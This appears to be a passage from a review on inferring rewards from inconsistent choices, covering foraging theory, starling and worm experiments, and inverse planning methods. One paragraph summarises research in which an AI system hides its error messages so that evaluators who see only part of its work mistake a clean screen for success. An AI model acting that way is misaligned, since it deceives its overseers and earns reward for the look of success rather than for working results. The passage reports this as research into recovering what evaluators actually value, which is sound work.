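The options on offer can also be evidence about the environment. Suppose item C grows only in rich places. An animal that has lived in both rich and lean places and finds only A and B can infer that it is somewhere lean, and it will take A 80% of the time. If it finds C beside them, it can infer that the next meal is close, and it will take B 61% of the time, up from 20%. Adding C, which the animal never eats, has increased B's share. This violates regularity, even though the animal wants only food and has drawn a sensible conclusion.

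An experimenter who added C to the tray in a lean laboratory would see the same switch, but there it would be a mistake, because the animal's intake would fall from 0.47 to 0.38 units per second. Fawcett and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in many tests of context effects, where the items on offer predict nothing about later ones but the animal may respond as if they did.

Transitivity can fail for the same reason. Suppose there is also an item D, with 4.5 units of food and 4 seconds of handling, which is worth 2.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.5 at γ = 1. A and B occur together in lean places (γ = 0.5), while occasional trays with B and D, or with D and A, occur only in rich ones (γ = 1). A perfect forager would take A over B (5 against 2), B over D (1 against 0.5) and D over A (0.5 against 0). These choices form a cycle, even though any other choice would get it less food.

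However, an observer might have trouble noticing this. With β = 0.46, the three preferences would be 80%, 56% and 56%, which add up to 1.91. This is below the triangle inequality's limit of 2, so an observer using that test would treat the animal as having a mixture of ordinary rankings.

In these examples the menu predicts how rich the place is. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, proved a more general result for an animal that maximises its rate of food gain while items appear and disappear. The best policy violates transitivity for some combinations of food values and of the chances that each item will vanish or return, and it violates IIA for some. These violations do not depend on the animal's hunger. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the two premises, which are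 that the items on offer now indicate what will be on offer soon and that at least one item has a different handling time from the rest.

The university's announcement illustrates this with a small property developer who buys, renovates and sells one house at a time. If the developer could always earn £5,000 a month (an invented figure) from odd jobs, that would be the background rate.

| House | Profit | Time | Worth after the cost of time | Stays on the market |
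|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 2 months | £20,000 | Sells this week |
| B | £48,000 | 5 months | £23,000 | Sells this week |
| C | £20,000 | 2 months | £10,000 | About 3 months |

If only A and B are for sale, the developer should buy B. If C is also for sale, the developer can renovate A in two months and then buy C, making £30,000 in total. Renovating B would take so long that C would be gone. So adding C, the worst house of the three, makes A the best purchase. An observer who saw only this week's purchases would find that adding C had reversed the preference between A and B. A learner who modelled the choice as one between "A now and then C" and "B now" would infer that the developer wants money and correctly works out how to make it.

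In the Nature News article, the economist Herbert Gintis similarly finds nothing anomalous in the result, because the animal really has more than three options once their chances of appearing and disappearing are part of the description. This seems right, and as in the mango example, the axioms hold for options described as the chooser sees them. But this does little to help a learner, who has a record of the trays and not of the animal's forecasts. Peter Trimmer, who co-wrote the paper, claims only that intransitive choices need not be errors, and accepts that many odd choices are errors.

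The menu can also be evidence about the options themselves. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* notes that McNamara and colleagues obtain violations of independence only when options may be unavailable later, and presents a model of human choice that does not need this condition. It also discusses an argument that people have prior expectations about what lotteries are worth, and that combining these with the stated odds using Bayes' rule can reverse their preferences. A learner who assumed that people believed only the stated odds would attribute the reversal to strange tastes.

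The models show that a good forager could violate the axioms because it is forecasting, but no experiment in this group shows that jays or hummingbirds did so for that reason. Latty suggests testing this directly by training animals on foods that differ in how likely they are to disappear and come back.

### A dangerous food as insurance

An option that an animal doesn't take can still change its best choice, because the animal might need that option later. Fawcett and colleagues explain this with the example of a forager that can starve or be killed by predators, and whose richer foods are in more dangerous places. When its reserves are high, it should feed where it is safe. When they are very low, it should feed where the food is richest, despite the danger. In between, its best choice depends on what options it would have if its reserves fell.

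Suppose an animal with moderate reserves can feed in the open wood or in the thicket. The thicket has no predators but little food, and a day there has a 20% chance of leaving the animal close to starvation. The open wood has enough food, but the animal has a 3% chance of being eaten there. If an animal close to starvation has nowhere better to go, it dies half the time. A day in the thicket then has a 10% risk of death, so the animal should choose the open wood.

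The animal's options could also include a riverbank with abundant food and a 10% chance of being eaten. It would have no reason to go there today, but if it were about to starve, it could go there and survive nine times in ten. That lowers the overall risk of a day in the thicket to 2%, so the animal should switch from the open wood to the thicket. Adding the most dangerous option therefore leads the animal to choose the safest one, which again violates regularity.

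The animal is minimising the same risk of death, with the same reserves, whether or not the riverbank is available. A learner that assigns each place a single value would wrongly conclude that the animal becomes more afraid of predators when the riverbank is available. The switch depends on the riverbank still being there tomorrow. Fawcett and colleagues point out that if today's options were unrelated to tomorrow's, one option could not change the value of another in this way.

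They credit this line of argument to models of regularity by Trimmer and of transitivity by Houston and colleagues. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes Trimmer's two models, in which an animal chooses which herd of prey to attack, and a herd it never attacks can still affect the choice. Waksberg and colleagues had argued earlier that irregular choice could outcompete rational choice even when conditions did not persist. Fawcett and colleagues reject that argument because the decision rules in the competition could not account for the animal's energy reserves. The competition therefore excluded the best rule, and an irregular rule could win by beating other poor rules.

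### Starlings that chose less food

The best evidence that animals bring expectations from the wild into the laboratory comes from an experiment in which starlings gave up most of their food. The experiment, reported in *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), adapted a procedure that Zentall and colleagues had developed with pigeons.

A starling pecked a key in the centre of a panel and then chose between two side keys. One key, called Info, changed colour as soon as the bird pecked it. On 20% of trials it showed a colour that always led to food 10 seconds later, and on the other 80% it showed a colour that never did. The other key, Noninfo, also changed to one of two colours, but each led to food half the time, so the bird learned nothing until the 10 seconds were up. A 25-second pause separated trials, whichever key the bird chose. The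 birds could not use the early information from Info, because seeing the no-food colour did not shorten the wait.

Each day the birds had up to 140 choices and 280 trials with only one key lit. Six birds completed the first experiment. Within ten sessions they were choosing Info 99.9% of the time, which gave them 60% less food than Noninfo would have.

The researchers then reduced how often Info gave food. When it did so on only 15% or 10% of trials, the birds still chose it almost every time, and at 10% they were giving up 80% of the available food. At 5%, their average preference for Info was about 75%, with large differences between birds. They switched firmly to Noninfo only when Info never gave food.

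To test whether the birds understood the colours, the researchers sometimes let them choose directly between two of the colours that normally appeared after a choice. The birds chose the colour for certain food over the two uncertain colours 89% and 83% of the time, but chose the colour for no food over the same two only 4% and 6% of the time. So they knew what the colours meant and preferred the ones that led to more food.

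A second experiment used three groups to test what attracted the birds to Info. A control group repeated the original procedure and again chose Info about 98% of the time. For another group, the news came at the end of the 10 seconds instead of the beginning, so both keys left the birds uncertain for equally long. These birds almost always chose Noninfo, the key with more food.

For the last group, no colour signalled certain food. When a peck on Info earned food, the key went dark and the food came 10 seconds later. If the birds had liked Info because they enjoyed seeing a rare, promising colour, they should have lost interest. They preferred Noninfo at first, but after a few sessions they switched and ended up choosing Info about 98% of the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues remark that these birds behaved less rationally the more they learned.

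### How a lost chase explains it

A wild predator that sees its prey escape goes back to hunting instead of waiting out the rest of the time the chase would have taken. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that starlings evaluate the two keys as if they could do the same.

Let $p$ be the chance of food, $t$ the wait after a choice and $s$ the search time, which in the laboratory is the pause between trials. If the animal has to sit through every wait, an option brings in food at the rate

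$$\frac{p}{s+t}.$$

This always favours the option with the higher $p$. If the animal can leave as soon as it gets bad news, it pays for the wait only when food is coming, and Info's rate becomes

$$\frac{p}{s+pt}.$$

That change alone is not enough. With the laboratory's 25-second pause, Info would yield 0.2 / 27 = 0.0074 rewards per second and Noninfo 0.5 / 35 = 0.0143, so even a bird that really could abandon lost chases should have chosen Noninfo. Info is the better choice only if search takes less than 3.3 seconds, or less than 1.25 seconds when Info gives food 10% of the time.

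So the explanation needs a second assumption, which Vasconcelos and colleagues state explicitly: when the birds compare two options, they also ignore the search time that both share. Without $s$, Info's rate is $p/(pt) = 1/t$, or 0.1 rewards per second, whatever $p$ is. Noninfo's rate is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. Info therefore looks twice as good at 20%, 10% and 5%.

Vasconcelos and colleagues base the second assumption on theories of learning in which a signal becomes attractive in proportion to how much it improves on the food expected in general. This expectation depends on search time, but it is the same for both signals, so it cancels out when the bird's preference follows the ratio of their attractiveness. They also argue that wild foragers usually meet one item at a time, so a shortcut that leads to poor choices between two items might rarely do much harm. In line with this, the time a bird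 took to peck each key when only that key was lit predicted which key it would choose when both were lit, even as preferences changed during learning.

The first assumption has the better adaptive support, because no wild starling has to wait beside an insect that has flown away. Ignoring search time is harder to defend as good foraging, because the choice between a quick small item and a slow large one should depend on it. In the running example, a starling that ignored search time would judge A and B by food per second of handling, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so it would prefer B after both kinds of training. The invented animal's change of preference fits a forager that counts search time, but these starlings did not behave like one.

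### What a learner would make of the starlings

The first learner uses the laboratory's rules, assumes that food is the only possible reward, and models behaviour as Boltzmann choice. The starlings chose Info 99.9% of the time, although it gives 0.3 fewer rewards per choice than Noninfo. The log odds are 6.9, so the learner infers that a reward is worth 6.9 / −0.3, or about −23, which would mean that starlings are averse to food. From the direct choices between colours, the same learner infers that a reward is worth between about +3 and +6.

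To resolve this contradiction, the learner might add a reward for information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Info's early signal carries 0.72 bits when food comes 20% of the time and 0.47 bits when it comes 10% of the time. The birds gave up 0.4 rewards per choice for those 0.47 bits, so each bit would have to be worth at least 0.85 rewards, or nearly two food pellets. A keeper who believed this might install lights that signal whether food is coming and expect the birds to accept less food in exchange.

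A third learner assumes that the birds want food but ignore shared search time and evaluate the options as if they could abandon a lost chase.

| Choice | Rewards per choice | Rewards per second, as the bird seems to count | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info at 20% or Noninfo | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.05 | Info 99.9% |
| Info at 10% or Noninfo | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.05 | Info almost always |
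| Info at 5% or Noninfo | 0.05 or 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.05 | Info about 75% |
| Info at 20% with late news, or Noninfo | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.02 or 0.05 | Noninfo almost always |
| Certain-food colour or an uncertain colour | 1 or 0.5 | 0.1 or 0.05 | Certain food 83–89% |
| No-food colour or an uncertain colour | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.05 | Uncertain 94–96% |

In every row the birds mostly chose the option with the higher number in the third column. This learner recovers a positive reward for food from all the choices, including those that left the birds with less food.

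The model fits the strengths of the preferences less well. According to the third column, choosing Info over Noninfo is as easy as choosing certain food over an uncertain colour, but the birds were far more consistent in choosing Info. The model also predicts no change at 5%, where the preference weakened. Vasconcelos and colleagues were predicting the direction of each preference, not its exact size, so these mismatches don't count against their account, but a learner would need more than this model to reproduce the percentages.

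The experiments also do not refute a taste for early news. A bird that simply enjoyed knowing sooner would also choose Info in the original procedure, lose interest when the news came late, and learn to read a dark key as good news. The lost-chase model has the advantage of explaining where such a taste might come from and why halving the amount of food barely affected it. The two explanations could both be true, if natural selection gave starlings a liking for early news because it saves time in the wild. A learner inferring what serves the bird's nutrition would then use the food reward, but one inferring what the bird enjoys could not rule out a reward for early news.

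### Fitting beliefs along with rewards

With the starlings, the researchers worked out by hand which beliefs would make sense of the choices. A program can search for them. The usual approach keeps Boltzmann choice but calculates each option's value from what the chooser expects:

$$P(i \mid r, b) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_o b(o \mid i)\, r(o)\Big).$$

Here $b(o \mid i)$ is the probability the chooser assigns to outcome $o$ if it takes option $i$, and $r(o)$ is the reward for that outcome. Ordinary reward inference sets $b$ to the true probabilities and infers only $r$, while joint inference estimates both.

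*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) is an early example for sequences of actions. It treats people's mistakes as good decisions based on wrong beliefs about how the world responds to their actions. For example, someone who has never flown a spacecraft may steer as if it stops when the engine does, which would work very well if that were true. The method first estimates these beliefs from tasks in which the person's goal is known. It can then hold the beliefs fixed and infer what the person wants in a new task. In simulations and a study with 12 people, this method inferred people's intentions more accurately than assuming that they understood the physics.

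Neuroscientists developed a related method for animals, called inverse rational control. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an animal cannot see everything relevant, keeps a running estimate of what it cannot see, and acts to maximise its own reward given that estimate. In a foraging task, the hidden fact might be whether a food box has refilled since the last visit. The method tries different assumptions about how fast the animal thinks boxes refill and how much it dislikes walking between them. It calculates the best policy for each combination and keeps the combination that makes the recorded actions most likely. The method recovered the right beliefs and rewards from simulated foragers, but this necessary test was an easy one because the simulated foragers reasoned as the method assumes.

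Researchers could use this kind of model to test whether the thirsty mice in the maze left the water port because they expected it to stay dry.

Beliefs matter in human comparisons for the simpler reason that people often judge things they can only partly see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see some of what an AI system did and guess the rest. If a program hides its error messages, an evaluator may take the clean screen as a sign that everything worked, and prefer it to a report of a fault. The evaluator wants working software, but a learner that ignores the evaluator's beliefs will infer a reward for clean screens. The paper shows that a learner that models what the evaluator could see can sometimes recover the right reward, but that in other cases no amount of feedback removes all the ambiguity.

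Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model the evaluator's beliefs directly. They work out when knowing those beliefs would be enough to determine what the evaluator values. Since nobody is likely to know the beliefs exactly, they also define a looser kind of model that only has to include the evaluator's real beliefs as one possibility.

### What beliefs cost in identifiability

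Adding beliefs makes the reward harder to infer, because choices depend on the product of beliefs and rewards. Suppose each of two dishes holds either a peanut or nothing, and a jay picks the red dish over the blue one 73% of the time. With β = 1, the difference in the chance of a peanut, times the value of a peanut, must equal 1. The jay may be certain that the peanut is in the red dish and value it at 1. It may think the chance of a peanut is 75% for red and 25% for blue, and value a peanut at 2. Or it may be certain that the peanut is in the blue dish and dislike peanuts, valuing one at −1. Observing more choices between the same dishes would never distinguish these three possibilities.

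The problem is familiar to economists. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), Charles Manski argued that choices alone are often consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and urged economists to ask people directly what they think is likely. An experimenter can't ask a starling, but the direct choices between colours served much the same purpose by showing that the birds expected food after the right colours. This ruled out one explanation for their preference for Info. Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals to infer people's expectations.

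In the foraging formula, beliefs about the habitat are confounded with any dislike of handling. If an animal finds each second of handling unpleasant by an amount $c$, an item is worth

$$e - (\gamma + c)h.$$

Choices between items depend only on the sum of γ and $c$. An animal that expects 0.9 units per second and does not mind the work will make the same choices as one that expects 0.5 and dislikes each second of work by 0.4 units. Observing which items each animal rejects when it meets them one at a time would not distinguish the two, since rejection depends on the same sum.

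Changing the search time does help, provided that the learner knows how γ changes with it. If the invented animal correctly believes that γ is 0.5 in the lean condition and 1 in the rich one, its two shares give β = 0.46 and a $c$ of almost exactly zero. If it learns slowly and instead believes that γ is 0.6 and 0.8, the same 200 choices give β = 1.15 and $c$ = 0.12, which would make cracking open A unpleasant enough to offset more than a unit of food. Both versions reproduce the totals perfectly. A keeper deciding whether to shell the nuts would want to know which is right, and to find out, the experimenter would have to measure separately how fast the animal learns about search times.

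Even a correct fit may not describe anything the animal believes. Fawcett and colleagues describe an animal that must survive for many days before it can breed, in a place where predators are either always common or always rare. Suppose that when predators are common, a careful animal has a 90% chance of surviving each day and a careless one has an 85% chance. After 100 days nearly all of both kinds are dead, so caution makes a useful difference only when predators are rare. Natural selection therefore favours behaviour suited to rare predators, even if predators are as likely to be common as rare. Beliefs fitted to this animal's choices would underestimate the danger, but the animal may have no estimate at all, and its behaviour is already the best available.

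The same caution applies to the starlings, which behave as if they could drop a lost chase even though they had thousands of trials in which to learn that they could not. They probably did not hold a false belief about the keys in the way a person might. A learner can still use the as-if belief to recover the reward for food, but it would be unwise to expect that belief to change with further evidence, as a real belief should.

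## Modelling inconsistency as a simple rule or a processing limit

The invented animal may have switched from A to B without inferring anything about its environment. Suppose it follows a simple rule of taking the large item unless C has been around, in which case it takes the quick one. If C mostly grows in rich places, the animal will usually pick the food a perfect forager would pick, even though it has no idea how long the next search will take.

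Such a rule can do almost as well as inference. Suppose the animal spends half its time in lean places and half in rich ones. It would average 0.75 units per second if it ate the better food in each, and 0.70 if it always ate A. If C's presence or absence matches the type of place 90% of the time, the animal would get 0.73 by following the rule, so perfect knowledge of search times would add only about 2%. The rule does better than always eating A as long as C matches the type of place more than 73% of the time.

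The rule fits the record if the animal departs from it in 20% of choices and notices C in 68% of the trials where it is present. The animal then takes A 80% of the time after lean training and 39% after rich training. Like the hidden-state model, the rule uses two numbers to fit two proportions. But here the choice depends on the cue and not on the search time, so with C present the animal would take A 39% of the time whether the next item was one second away or ten.

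This fit does not depend on what A and B are worth to the animal. The 80% and the 39% measure lapses and attention, so the learner recovers no values. It could still infer that the animal wants food, because a rule like this would spread by bringing in food, but that inference would be based on ecology rather than on the 200 choices.

### A race between options

The best-studied simple rule in starlings involves no comparison between options. A starling that meets an option on its own responds faster when the option is better. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* describes the Sequential Choice Model, which assumes that when a starling meets two options together, each triggers its own response time, just as it would alone. The apparent choice is whichever response comes first.

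Response times vary from one occasion to the next, so the worse option sometimes wins. In the simplest version, a response is equally likely at every moment until it happens. If the mean response times are $t_A$ and $t_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{t_B}{t_A + t_B}.$$

A bird that takes 1 second on average to peck A and 3 seconds to peck B would choose A 75% of the time. This matches Boltzmann choice with β = 1 if the value of each option is minus the logarithm of its mean response time. A learner using the Boltzmann formula would therefore fit the choices perfectly, and the inferred values would measure how readily the bird responds to each option.

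Readiness is a good measure of value only if it reflects what the option is worth now. Earlier experiments showed that it also reflects how hungry the bird was during training and what else was available then. Like any random-utility model, the race satisfies regularity as long as each option's response time is independent of the menu. Violations would have to come from something that changes the response times, such as training.

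In *Choosing fast and simply*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik (2020) attribute this mechanism to how rarely animals in the wild encounter two options at once. If two kinds of prey are each in view 1% of the time, independently of each other, both are in view only 0.01% of the time.

The model predicts that birds should respond faster in a choice than to a single option, because slow responses tend to lose the race and so are never recorded. If birds weighed up the options when they chose, choices should take longer. In the example above, the bird would take 0.75 seconds on average to peck in a choice, whichever option it pecked. That is slightly faster than its usual response to A and much faster than its usual response to B.

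Monteiro and colleagues tested this with nine starlings and six options, which gave one to four pellets after 5 to 20 seconds. The birds met the options singly and in every possible pair. The options they pecked sooner when shown singly were also the ones they chose more often in pairs. On average, the birds responded at least as fast in choices as they did to single options, and the speed-up was greatest for the poorest options. They rarely chose the option that gave one pellet after 10 seconds, but when they did, they responded about 25 seconds sooner than when it was shown singly.

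The same experiment gives a better idea of how starlings treat search time. When two options had the same ratio of food to delay, the birds preferred the larger, later one, as they should if they counted some of the pause between trials. The formula that best predicted their rankings was

$$\frac{\text{food}}{w \times \text{pause} + \text{delay}},$$

with $w$ at 8%. The starlings that chose early information behaved as if $w$ were zero. For the invented animal, any $w$ between 14% and 100% would make A better after lean training and B better after rich training. At 8%, as at zero, B would be better after both.

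Response times also predicted the choices of the seven starlings that had learned four signals in two separate settings. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* simulated choices by drawing a random response time for each signal from trials where it appeared alone, then picking the signal with the shorter time. For the two signals with equal delays, the simulation predicted that the birds would choose the one that had been better in its setting 70.3% of the time. They chose it 69.7% of the time.

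The birds remembered the delays correctly, since their pecking at both signals peaked at about 10 seconds when the researchers withheld food on some trials. In an earlier version of the experiment, the effect of training context was large enough to offset a four-second difference in delay. Starlings were indifferent between a 10-second signal that had been the worse of two in training and a 14-second signal that had been the better of two. A learner who ignored the training would conclude that these birds did not mind waiting another four seconds.

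The model was less accurate for the 5-second and 10-second signals that had both been the better option in their settings. It predicted a 37.9% share for the 10-second signal, but the observed share was 19.8%. The birds pecked both signals after about 0.6 seconds, close to their fastest possible response, so their response times could not differ much. The researchers accept that something other than a race must have contributed to the strong preference for the 5-second signal.

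Evidence is mixed on whether animals respond faster to two options than to one. According to *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, four studies found faster responses to two options and two found no difference. But White, Preston and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Choose*, found slower responses in rats. They trained 25 rats to respond to single lights, a bright one for a 16% sugar solution and a dim one for a 4% solution, before showing them both together. In the first session with choices, the rats took 625 milliseconds to respond to two lights and 521 to one. Fifteen of the rats continued for five sessions, and the difference shrank but did not disappear.

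An independent race cannot make responses slower, so these rats must have been doing something else. They may have compared the rewards, or a second light may have distracted them. White and colleagues point out that starlings often take seconds to respond, which could hide a delay of a tenth of a second. So even in starlings, the race may be a good approximation but not the whole mechanism. A learner can use the time an animal takes to accept a single item as a second measure of preference, which does not depend on any menu.

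### When one smell weakens another

A processing limit can alter values at the moment of choice. Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, studied this in the worm *C. elegans*, whose odour preferences can form a cycle. The worm has 302 neurons, and only two pairs, AWC and AWA, guide it towards attractive airborne smells. The two AWC neurons, AWC-ON and AWC-OFF, differ from each other.

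Cohen and colleagues put 200 to 400 worms on each plate with two odours and added different amounts of a third. The third odour did not significantly change the worms' preference between the first two when the neurons for both could sense it equally. When it mainly affected the neurons for the preferred odour, it could weaken the preference or, in some combinations, reverse it. For example, worms sense benzaldehyde with both AWC neurons and pyrazine with AWA. Adding butanone, which only AWC-ON senses, weakened the preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine.

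Cohen and colleagues explain this by normalisation, in which a neuron's other inputs scale down its response to any one input. This helps a neuron with a limited range of activity handle both faint and strong smells. In a simple version, an odour with strength $v$ produces the signal

$$\frac{v}{1+c},$$

where $c$ is the strength of the third odour in the same neuron. Suppose A has strength 6 and B has strength 4, and worms split between them in proportion to the signals. Without a third odour, 60% of them go to A. If a third odour adds $c = 1$ in both neurons, the signals fall to 3 and 2 and the split stays the same. If it affects only A's neuron, the signals are 3 and 4, and A's share falls to 43%.

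The team also tested mutant worms that had two AWC-ON neurons instead of one AWC-ON and one AWC-OFF. In these worms, smaller amounts of the third odour were enough to reverse the preference, as the explanation predicts. However, sharing a neuron is not enough to cause a reversal. AWC-OFF senses both pentanedione and benzaldehyde, yet adding pentanedione did not change the preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine.

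Worms found a mixture of benzaldehyde and butanone more attractive than benzaldehyde alone, which is evidence against the idea that they avoid the two together because the combination smells like something harmful. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard the reversals as a side effect of how the worm's neurons work. An adaptive explanation would have to be that the circuit performs well over the range of smells worms encounter, but little is known about their life in the wild.

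Iwanir and colleagues found a similar asymmetry behind the worms' cyclic preferences. A faint background of diacetyl weakened the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole, and a moderate one turned it into repulsion. A background of trimethylthiazole did not affect their attraction to diacetyl. In recordings of neural activity, each odour weakened AWA's response to the other. But only trimethylthiazole on a background of diacetyl increased activity in AWC, which makes worms turn away from their current path.

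A learner could allow for this by measuring how attractive each odour is by itself and then estimating how much each background changes that. The first step would often be enough to predict which odour worms prefer, since Iwanir and colleagues found that in over 85% of pairs they typically preferred the one that was more attractive by itself. But a learner who saw only choices made with diacetyl in the air would infer that worms dislike trimethylthiazole, even though they normally approach it.

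### A bias that protects against noise

Sometimes a bias improves choices even while making them intransitive. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues studied people who judged options from a stream of evidence. Three experiments suggested that people use "selective integration", which means that at each moment they discard some of the information about whichever option looks worse.

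An invented example shows how this produces a cycle. Three options are equally good overall, but their values vary over three moments.

| Option | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose a person halves the value of whichever option is worth less at each moment. When comparing X and Y, they count X as 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5 and Y as 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5, so they prefer X, which was worth more at two of the three moments. By the same calculation, they prefer Y to Z and Z to X. In a fourth experiment, Tsetsos and colleagues gave people options with this pattern and found significant cycles in their majority choices.

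Selective integration helps when noise affects the totals after the person has added up the evidence. Suppose P has values of 4, 3 and 5 and Q has values of 3, 4 and 3. P's true total is higher by 2. With selective integration, the totals are 10.5 and 7, a gap of 3.5. If late noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 2, a person who counts everything equally will choose P 84% of the time, and one who uses selective integration will choose it 96%.

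The bias can also lead to worse choices, for instance when the better option has one large advantage and several small disadvantages. If P's values were 6, 3 and 3 and Q's were 3, 4 and 4, selective integration would favour Q, although P's total is higher by 1. Whether the bias improves choices overall depends on how common such cases are and how noisy the person's decisions are. Tsetsos and colleagues found that people with more late noise relied more on selective integration, as expected if it compensates for noise. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* later found the same relationship across 144 people.

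A mixture of ordinary rankings might explain these cycles, as with other majority cycles. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* (2016), Tsetsos and colleagues deny that combining different choices created their result. They argue that people valued an option differently depending on what they were comparing it with, favouring the one that was ahead more often. In the example of X, Y and Z, the same late noise would give each preference a strength of 69%. The three strengths add up to 2.07, just over the triangle inequality's limit of 2, so an experimenter would need a lot of data to rule out a mixture.

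A learner who pooled comparisons of all three pairs equally would correctly give X, Y and Z the same value. A learner who saw only comparisons of X and Y would infer, with β = 1, that their values differ by 0.81. To correct for the bias, the learner would need to know what the person saw at each moment as well as what they chose.

### Writing the bias down

If a learner knows which rule the chooser follows, it can put the rule into the behavioural model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) for people with false beliefs and people whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $r$ at delay $d$ is worth

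$$\frac{r}{1+kd}.$$

Suppose someone with $k = 1$ values a salad at 16 and a doughnut at 10. From home, the doughnut shop is 4 minutes away and the salad bar is 6, so the doughnut is worth 10/5 = 2 and the salad 16/7 ≈ 2.3. The person sets off for the salad. One minute from the doughnut shop, with the salad bar still 3 minutes away, the doughnut is worth 5 and the salad 4, so the person goes in for a doughnut.

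Evans and colleagues distinguished people who foresee this change from people who do not. Someone who foresees it may take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. A learning algorithm that assumes near-optimal planning would have to treat the detour as a mistake, but one with the right model can take it as evidence that the person wants the salad and expects to be tempted. The method assigns a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs and degree of impatience, and updates it according to how well that combination predicts the route. Evans and colleagues also showed people the same kinds of choices, and those people explained them by systematic biases too.

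The drawback is that someone must think of each bias before it can be modelled. A researcher whose model includes temptation but not habit will mistake habits for temptation or taste. For animals, the list of biases would have to include rules that no human would think of, such as the effects of diacetyl on a worm.

### Learning the bias from data

A learner could instead try to discover the rule from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turned rewards into actions in small grid worlds, then used the network to infer rewards. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, which the researchers did not build into the network.

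Without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot separate the planner from the reward, because an agent that seeks food skilfully would behave identically to one that hates food but always does the opposite of what it wants. Shah and colleagues tried two methods of separating them. One first trained the network on tasks where the rewards were known. The other initially assumed that the person was close to optimal, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Both methods also require the person to plan in the same way in every task.

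Learning the planner could give modestly better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and using one instead of an exact planner lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need a compromise between flexible methods and knowledge of human biases.

Neural networks have improved since 2019, so the approximation may now be less of a drawback, but the need for extra assumptions remains. Animal experimenters are well placed to supply these assumptions. They can include choices where the reward is hardly in doubt, such as one peanut against two, and use these to learn how the animal chooses before inferring how much it values raisins.

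### Fitting limited attention

Another compromise is to assume that the chooser plans well but with limited resources. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who attends to only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others did not exist. Each set of objects $C$ has a score,

$$\text{expected reward} - \text{number of objects in } C + \text{bias},$$

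and the driver picks a set with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The first two terms favour noticing only the objects that matter. The bias represents habits of attention, which may have been useful where the driver learned them. As Banerjee and colleagues suggest, a driver from North Dakota may look for ice by default, while one from southern California may ignore it.

They tested the method in a grid world where reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a parked car lost 100 and hitting a traffic cone lost 10. Ice carried no penalty, but a car on ice had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and recorded 125 trips by each. The method recovered biases about ice and cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers usually attend to parked cars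 whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about that bias.

Banerjee and colleagues then asked whether a learner that assumed full attention could explain the same behaviour by adding rewards. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. The learner was given the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice, especially between cones. It could also adjust the noise and the discount rate. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed the two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first, mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

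This shows that the obvious reward, a liking for ice, cannot substitute for inattention. It doesn't rule out other rewards, because the learner could use only those few bonuses. A separate reward for every square might have fitted better, but it would have been useless on a different road.

The method also worked in a more realistic simulator, using ten traffic scenes from real recordings. It needed 80 short trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, to estimate three biases. These drivers were simulated too, so nobody has yet shown that the method works on people. The method also assumes that the rewards are known and infers only the biases. An observer of animals would need to infer both together, which Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work. Doing so would raise the problem seen in human comparison data, where low attention and a small difference in value can look the same.

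### Agents that are still learning

Some inconsistencies occur because the chooser is still learning. Rivalan and colleagues' mice, for instance, took weeks to get good at telling volumes of water apart. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically what an observer can infer in such cases, for two kinds of agent.

The first is a no-regret learner. Its regret is the total reward it has missed by not taking the best action from the start. This grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average loss per choice shrinks to zero. An observer can do nearly as well as such an agent by copying its most recent action, but cannot in general learn more than which action is best. The proof uses an agent that always takes the same action. Its behaviour would be the same whether it valued that action at 1 and everything else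 at 0, or valued everything equally.

The second kind of agent makes Boltzmann choices based on its current estimates of the rewards, which become more accurate over time. Its mistakes are informative because those that lose more reward are less frequent. To estimate the rewards, the observer can count all the choices so far, take logarithms of the proportions and divide by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks as choices accumulate, provided the agent learns fast enough.

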